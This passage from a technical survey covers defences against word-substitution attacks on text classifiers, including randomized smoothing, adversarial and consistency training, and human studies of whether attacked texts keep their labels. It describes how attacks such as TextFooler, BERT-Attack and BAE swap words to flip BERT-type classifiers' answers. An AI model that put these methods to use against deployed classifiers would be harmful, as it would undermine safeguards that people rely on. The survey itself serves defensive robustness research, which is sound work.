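A defender can also train on altered copies and then classify each submitted text once, without a vote. Jia and colleagues tested this in 2019 by adding random synonym variants of the IMDB reviews to the training set, each with its original label. Accuracy was 35% under an attack that searched for harmful combinations of synonyms, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 75% after training with their interval method.

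Training on random variants helps a network do well on average, but an attacker looks for exceptions. If a review has 10³¹ variants and the network misclassifies only one in a million, it still misclassifies 10²⁵ of them, and random training copies will almost never include any of these.

The same network would be nearly perfect as the base classifier for a vote. An error rate of one in a million makes the top label's lead almost 1, and the overlap argument turns this average into a guarantee for every text in the threat set. SAFER trains in much the same way as Jia and colleagues' augmented model, but on longer word lists. With the vote added, it certifies 81.16% accuracy on IMDB with a CNN, though the attacker uses a different word list.

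Training on harmful variants is a stronger alternative to training on random ones. In the version Zeng and colleagues tested, the defender replaces a word with the synonym that most increases the network's loss, and adds the result to the training data. The table compares this method with RanMASK at 90% masking on AG News under three attacks. One of them, BERT-Attack, uses BERT to suggest replacement words.

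| Accuracy under attack (%) | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15.8 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| Training on harmful variants, no vote | 23.7 | 39.1 | 49.7 |
| RanMASK, averaged scores | 42.7 | 30.0 | 45.4 |
| RanMASK, votes | 55.1 | 41.1 | 57.5 |

The comparison is fairer with averaged scores. On that basis, training on harmful variants did better than RanMASK against two of the three attacks, although it offers no certificate. RanMASK did better on IMDB. With averaged scores and 30% masking, its accuracy under TextFooler was 23.5%, compared with 2.5% for training on harmful variants.

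Training on harmful variants also relies more on the copied label being correct. A synonym that greatly increases the loss may expose a weakness in the network, or it may change the meaning of the text. Choosing the worst synonym therefore tends to select variants with wrong labels, whereas random sampling includes them only as often as they occur.

### Training the copies to agree

Cross-entropy loss is averaged over all copies of all texts, but a certificate depends on the lead for each text separately. With the deletion noise from before, if f correctly labels 75% of the copies of each of two reviews, both reviews get a certificate for five edits. If it correctly labels all copies of one review and half the copies of the other, its average accuracy is the same, but the first review has a radius of 13 and the second has no certificate. Cohen and colleagues suspected that training directly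 for certified accuracy at a chosen radius could work better.

A *consistency loss* addresses this by rewarding agreement among the copies of a text. Jeong and Shin proposed one for noisy images in 2020. The defender makes several copies z of each training text and averages the probabilities that the network assigns to them. Let F_c(z) be the probability of class c for one copy and F̄_c the average over the copies. The extra loss for a copy is

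λ · Σ F̄_c · ln(F̄_c / F_c(z)), summed over all classes c,

where λ sets its weight. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the copy gets exactly the average probabilities, and grows as they move apart. Jeong and Shin add another term that rewards a confident average.

The consistency loss doesn't use labels, so a defender could also apply it to unlabelled texts. But it requires a stronger assumption than copying the original text's label to each perturbed copy. Cross-entropy allows the network to be confident about a copy that contains clear evidence for the label and unsure about one that contains none. The consistency loss penalises that difference, as if every copy contained equally good evidence.

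Suppose half of a positive review's copies are informative and get a probability of 0.95 for "positive", while the other half are empty and get 0.5. The average consistency loss at λ = 1 is 0.19. The network can't become more confident about the empty copies, because negative reviews produce the same ones. But it can lower its confidence in the informative copies to 0.7, which reduces the consistency loss to 0.02. Cross-entropy rises by only 0.15, so the total loss falls slightly. Both versions of the network cast the same votes, but the less confident one is closer to misclassifying the informative copies.

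If λ is too large, the network can reduce the consistency loss to zero by giving every text the same probabilities. Consistency losses are therefore most useful when the noisy copies contain the evidence for the label but the network's predictions on them still vary. With deletion noise, these losses also push the network to treat "This film was not funny" and "This film was funny" alike, which makes the vote more stable but leaves the classifier less able to tell the two reviews apart.

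### Models reached only through prompts

A defender who can only prompt a language model has to adapt the noise and the instructions to the model, for instance by repairing the noisy copies before classifying them, as in self-denoising. The prompt can include fixed examples of noisy texts with their answers, but the defender then has to decide, as in training, whether a damaged example should keep its original label.

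Instructions can also determine how the classifier labels copies that no longer show their original label. A trained network gives them whichever label was more common among such copies in training. Chen and colleagues instead instruct their safety detector to answer "safe" in unclear cases. This suits a detector with a very low threshold, because a single copy labelled unsafe can be enough to flag a request.

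For an ordinary two-class vote, it would be better to let the model answer "unclear" and ignore those answers when choosing the winner. The overlap argument still applies, because an attack can change the share of each real label by at most D. An unclear answer lowers the winner's share but doesn't raise the runner-up's, so it reduces the lead half as much as a wrong answer does.

With a deletion rate of 95% and no other errors, the difference is considerable:

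| Copies without evidence | Edits certified if they all get the wrong label | Edits certified if they all get "unclear" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 11 |
| 40% | 2 | 6 |

A trained classifier could also return "unclear" whenever its probabilities are nearly equal. This doesn't help when the noise flips a copy's correct label, since nothing in "This film was funny" shows that a "not" was deleted.

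## Do the altered texts keep their labels?

Training on noise copies the original's label onto altered texts that nobody has read. Several groups of researchers have asked people to judge altered texts, but most used texts produced by attacks, so their results apply more directly to the threat set than to the noise.

### Readers' verdicts on attacked reviews

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran nine published attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews and showed 378 adults altered texts that the classifiers then mislabelled. Each reader marked five attacked and five untouched texts, all of 50 words or fewer, as positive or negative, and never saw two versions of the same text. The answers matched the data set's label for 88.78% of the untouched texts and 71.86% of the attacked ones.

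Readers disagreed with 11% of the labels even on untouched texts, so the attacks account for only part of the 28% mismatch. If each attack either preserves a text's label or reverses it, and readers otherwise err as often as before, then the attacks reversed the labels of 22% of the texts. If the attacks instead made readers choose at random between the two labels, they did so for 44% of the texts.

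The table shows seven of the nine attacks. The last column comes from a separate question, in which readers saw both versions of a text and rated from 1 to 4 how well the altered version kept the original meaning.

| Attack | Source of the new words | Original label kept (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.9 | 2.47 |
| FGA (a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' attack) | Counter-fitted vectors | 84.2 | 2.67 |
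| PWWS (Ren and colleagues' attack) | WordNet | 74.8 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Language model | 71.1 | 2.07 |
| PSO | HowNet | 63.5 | 1.99 |
| BAE | Language model | 55.4 | 1.7 |
| CLARE | Language model | 55.4 | 1.7 |

Each percentage is based on roughly 210 answers, so its standard error is about three percentage points. The results for TextFooler and FGA did not differ significantly from those for unaltered texts. For BAE and CLARE, readers did little better than chance. Both methods use a language model to propose words that fit the sentence, and "dull" fits into "This film was ..." as well as "funny" does.

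The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers chose the original label. A certified radius in words is therefore of little use for predicting whether an altered text keeps its label, at least for short reviews like these.

### Same meaning and same label

Other studies tested whether the changes preserved meaning and found much worse results. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) took 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack method and data set. They collected ten ratings of each, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), on whether the changes preserved the original meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Alzantot and colleagues' attack averaged 2.70, both below the 4 that Morris and colleagues require.

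Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people judge whether single word swaps, shown with a few words of context, preserved the meaning. Of 100 TextFooler swaps, 24% scored above "somewhat agree", compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. An attack usually makes several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every swap passes. At a pass rate of 24%, two independent swaps both pass 6% of the time, and three all pass 1.4% of the time. Averaging over the number of swaps in real attacks, they estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve the meaning. Swaps in one text aren't independent, but they argue that their estimate, if anything, understates the failure rate.

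So about 4% of TextFooler's attacks pass this test of meaning, while Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers gave the original label to 86% of its texts. The two studies used different texts and methods, but a gap this large must come mainly from asking about meaning in one and the label in the other. "The acting was superb" and "The photography was superb" mean different things, but both are favourable. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* found that 75.4% of PWWS's replacements in news stories were synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word. In the paper's example, "I highly recommend it" could become "I highly urge it", a bad paraphrase that a reader would still count as praise.

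Preserving a text's meaning doesn't guarantee that its label stays the same. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Such cases are rare in sentiment and topic classification, so texts that pass a strict test of meaning usually keep their label. However, the test also rejects many texts whose label hasn't changed.

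The wording of the question also matters. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people tend to say yes when the texts share most of their words. *Text-CRS* put this question to an early 2023 version of ChatGPT, which judged 73% of successful attack texts similar to the originals. The share ranged from 53% for reordered words to 89% for inserted synonyms, both on Amazon reviews. For TextFooler it was 58% on AG News and 85% on the much longer IMDB reviews. The paper explains that small changes are harder to detect in long texts. If so, the test partly measures how well a change is hidden, and a single unnoticed "not" can reverse a review's meaning. The people in Morris and colleagues' study gave TextFooler's IMDB reviews an average of 3.41 out of 5 for preserving meaning.

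### What the 90% in Adversarial GLUE refers to

For *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues built a test set from attacks on five language tasks. Five trained annotators labelled each candidate text, and a text was kept only if at least four of them chose its original label. The researchers report in the abstract that around 90% of the attack texts either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which proposes a similar procedure for Tibetan, repeats the figure.

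The paper's breakdown is less dramatic. Automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of the texts, because they didn't fool two other models or because too many words had changed. Of the rest, 30% to 40% failed because annotators didn't agree, and 20% to 30% because the majority chose a different label. So annotators rejected between 4 and 12 of every 100 attack texts for a changed label.

Even the 20% to 30% figure is probably too high for attacks in general, because the annotators saw only texts that had fooled all three models. If an edit turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, good models should all change their answers. Selecting texts that change several models' answers therefore also tends to select texts whose true label has changed.

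Annotator agreement can be used for comparisons within each task. The table gives Fleiss' kappa before human filtering. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Task | TextBugger (misspellings) | TextFooler (similar vectors) | BERT-Attack (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
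| Inference (RTE) | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Are the two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

In every task, the label is clearer after a misspelling than after a word substitution. RanMASK counts either as one changed word, so its radius does not distinguish a typo that any reader can correct from a substitution that may reverse the label. Agreement on QNLI is low even for misspellings, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the task rather than the attacks.

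### A single swap from a certified list

In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) come closest to testing the threat set of an actual certificate. They used Jia and colleagues' synonym lists, the same lists used to compare CISS with SAFER. They made one swap per sentence, choosing the pair of words for which a sentiment classifier's outputs differed most. Three annotators judged each sentence before and after the swap, and the study used their median answer.

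The swap left the sentiment unchanged in 85 of 100 ordinary film-review sentences. Zhang and colleagues also altered the same sentences until the swap changed a classifier's answer, and in those versions it left the sentiment unchanged 71% of the time. A certificate for these lists covers every such swap and every combination of them.

Annotator error could explain much of the first result. If the median answer is wrong for 8% of sentences, independently before and after the swap, the two answers will differ in 15% of cases even when no label has changed. Explaining the 71% in the same way would require an error rate of almost 18%, so some of those swaps probably did change the sentiment. One of the published examples replaces "bad" with "unhealthy".

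### From attacks to random draws

Training requires an estimate of how often a random copy keeps its label, and attacks give a biased one. Suppose that a random edit changes the true label of 2% of texts, and that the classifier's answer changes in nine out of ten of these cases. On the other 98%, the edit causes the classifier to make a mistake one time in twenty. An attacker who tries one random edit per text and keeps those that change the classifier's answer will collect real label changes from 1.8% of the texts and classifier mistakes from 4.9%. The real changes then make up 27% of the "successful attacks", although only 2% of the random edits changed a label. By this reasoning, attack studies overstate how often the noise changes labels.

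The smoothing noise alters far more words than most attacks do. SAFER replaces nearly every word that belongs to a large synonym group, while Wang and colleagues discarded word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words.

Random synonym noise may contain few real synonyms, judging by the candidate lists. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* takes words that TextFooler had changed in news stories and looks up each word's 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors. On average, WordNet listed only 1.2 of the 30 as synonyms, and 0.2 as synonyms in the right sense. Another 1.6 were other forms of the same word, and none were antonyms. The paper considers the remaining 27 mostly unrelated to the original word, though nobody rated them. A uniform draw from such a list would pick a WordNet synonym about once in 25 times. SAFER's similarity threshold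 of 0.8 should exclude many of these neighbours, but its chains of synonyms can lead to other distant words. The lists in *Text-CRS* have 50 to 250 entries, so they can hardly consist mainly of synonyms.

For randomly sampled perturbations, the main evidence on labels comes from classifiers rather than human readers. Hauser and colleagues made eight copies of each text and, in each copy, replaced 40% of the words, not counting very common ones, with random words whose cosine similarity to the original word was at least 0.5. They then added up BERT's scores for the copies. The table gives accuracy on unattacked texts.

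| | AG News (%) | Yelp (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT, original text only | 94.57 | 97.31 |
| Ordinary BERT, eight random copies | 87.89 | 94.50 |
| BERT trained on altered texts too, eight random copies | 93.84 | 96.59 |

The middle row is the most informative about labels, because a network trained on noise can learn to use whatever clues remain, while ordinary BERT has to treat the copies as normal text. For most texts, the sum over eight copies still gave the original label. However, the sum hides individual copies that BERT classified differently, and BERT may not judge damaged text as a reader would. The difference between the last two rows shows the benefit of training on altered texts, which was six points on AG News and two on Yelp.

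A masked text keeps its label if the label can still be inferred from the remaining words. Zeng and colleagues illustrate RanMASK with "I truly like this movie" and copies that keep three of the five words. "Like" survives in six of the ten possible copies. One of the other four keeps "I", "truly" and "this", which could just as well come from a complaint, so a reader could only guess the label. The classifier in the illustration labels that copy negative, but training would still assign it the label "positive".

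Readers could measure how often altered texts keep their labels by labelling random copies, with "can't tell" allowed as an answer. If 300 random copies all kept their label, the true rate of change would be below 1% with 95% confidence, which is low enough for training. The same sample would be almost useless for a threat set, because an attacker can search for the rare copies whose labels change.

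### When the answer should have changed

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls an edited text an *obstinate adversarial example* if the edit changes the true label but the classifier, which labelled the original correctly, still gives the same answer. In an ordinary attack, the answer changes but the true label doesn't. The paper builds obstinate examples by replacing one word with an antonym. It acknowledges that the swap may not always change the true label, so it uses two tasks in which the label usually should change.

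Standard robustness tests can give a classifier a higher score for ignoring a change in meaning. One reviewer in Zhang and colleagues' data wrote that a film "resembles a bad high school production of grease". The BAE attack replaced "bad" with "great", and a robustly trained classifier switched to "positive" with 56% confidence. The test counted this as a successful attack, which lowered the classifier's robustness score, although the new word made the switch reasonable.

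A test set of *counterfactual* pairs, in which each review has a partner that differs from it in one word and has the opposite label, would expose the problem. As with "This film was not funny", a correct label with a certificate for one change means an error on the partner, and so

certified accuracy at one word ≤ error rate.

A classifier that labels 90% of these texts correctly can be both correct and certified on at most 10% of them. This limit holds for any base classifier, noise or training method. Ordinary test sets contain few such pairs, so a classifier can have both high accuracy and high certified accuracy on them.

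The number of sentences affected can still be estimated for an ordinary test set. RanMASK's corrected median on SST-2 is one word, so if its certificates are valid, the vote on at least half of the sentences is correct and certified to stay the same when any one word changes. If changing a single word can reverse the sentiment of half of those sentences, at least a quarter of all test sentences have a one-word edit that the vote must get wrong.

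### How few words it takes

The number of words needed to change a label depends on the task. These examples are invented:

| Task | Original | Edit | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | "Striker misses final with knee injury" | "Striker" → "Minister", "final" → "summit" | Sport becomes politics |
| Sentiment | "The plot is never boring" | "never" → "always" | Positive becomes negative |
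| Inference | "All the guests ate fish", so "Anna, a guest, ate fish" | "All" → "Some" | The conclusion no longer follows |
| Arithmetic | "Four boxes hold six eggs each. How many eggs?" | "six" → "five" | 24 becomes 20 |

Length protects the topic of a news story and, to a lesser extent, the verdict of a review, because an attacker who reverses one remark leaves the others standing. In inference, length helps much less, since a single quantifier, name or negation can decide the answer. In arithmetic, changing almost any number changes the answer. (For harmful requests, the K − 1 limit marks the same kind of boundary.)

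Classifiers don't always take these decisive words into account. *Adversarial GLUE* includes hand-written tests of how well a model handles negation and the order of events. The large version of BERT answered 16% of them correctly, compared with 42% of the texts altered by TextFooler. Many of the certified schemes use some form of BERT as the base classifier, so they add noise to the input of a model that already tends to miss such words.

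### Similarity thresholds and model judges

Most attacks and some defences use an automatic filter to keep the meaning intact, usually a minimum similarity between word vectors or sentence vectors. Morris and colleagues found that people on average agree that the meaning survives when the minimum cosine similarity is 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. TextFooler requires only 0.5 for words. SAFER requires 0.8, but Ye and colleagues process their word vectors further, so this value may not be exactly comparable with 0.9.

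With the stricter limits and a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4. The limit on word vectors accounted for most of the drop. Without it, the success rate went back up to 87.1% on IMDB and 74.6% on Yelp. The drop doesn't prove that all the excluded attacks had changed the label, because the limits were set by ratings of meaning. Hauser and colleagues also point out that people accepted some swaps well below 0.9.

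Filtering may help training too. Morris and colleagues added attack texts, with their original labels, to the training data for a film-review classifier. Adding the 7,382 texts from ordinary TextFooler lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, while adding the 825 from the stricter version raised it slightly. The stricter version may have done better because fewer of its texts had wrong labels, or because it added fewer texts.

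Mrkšić and colleagues designed counter-fitted word vectors to separate antonyms from synonyms, and the vectors do this well. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* reports that a threshold on counter-fitted similarity separated antonyms from correct synonyms with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For synonyms in the wrong sense, the score was only 0.63. However, the antonyms came from WordNet, and a label can also depend on words that no dictionary lists as opposites. For example, Morris and colleagues show an attack that changes the description of a film from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable".

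Sentence vectors are a much weaker safeguard. In the same paper's tests, replacing up to ten words per news story with antonyms lowered sentence similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even random common words left similarity at roughly 0.8 or higher, and many attacks set their threshold at around 0.85 or below. A filter that compares whole texts this way, like CluCERT's, can therefore pass a copy with the opposite label. Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because the similarity scores for good and bad swaps overlap heavily.

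Human filtering is more reliable, but it also depends on what annotators are asked. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* suggests keeping a text only if every annotator rates it 4 or 5 out of 5 as an acceptable version of the original, based on appearance and meaning. This rule is strict, but a text may still look very similar to the original when a single changed word alters its label. It is therefore safer to ask annotators for the label as well, as Wang and colleagues did.

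A language model could check far more altered texts than people can read to see whether they keep their labels. It should label each altered text without being given the original, and label unaltered texts in the same way to show its normal error rate. But a model used this way is itself a classifier, so an attack on the base classifier may also work on it. An edit that preserved the label would then appear to have changed it. The task is easier if the model is given both versions and the original label, because it only has to decide whether the edit changes the label. A defender can do this when checking training data or a test set, but not when a user submits a text, because the defender doesn't have the original.
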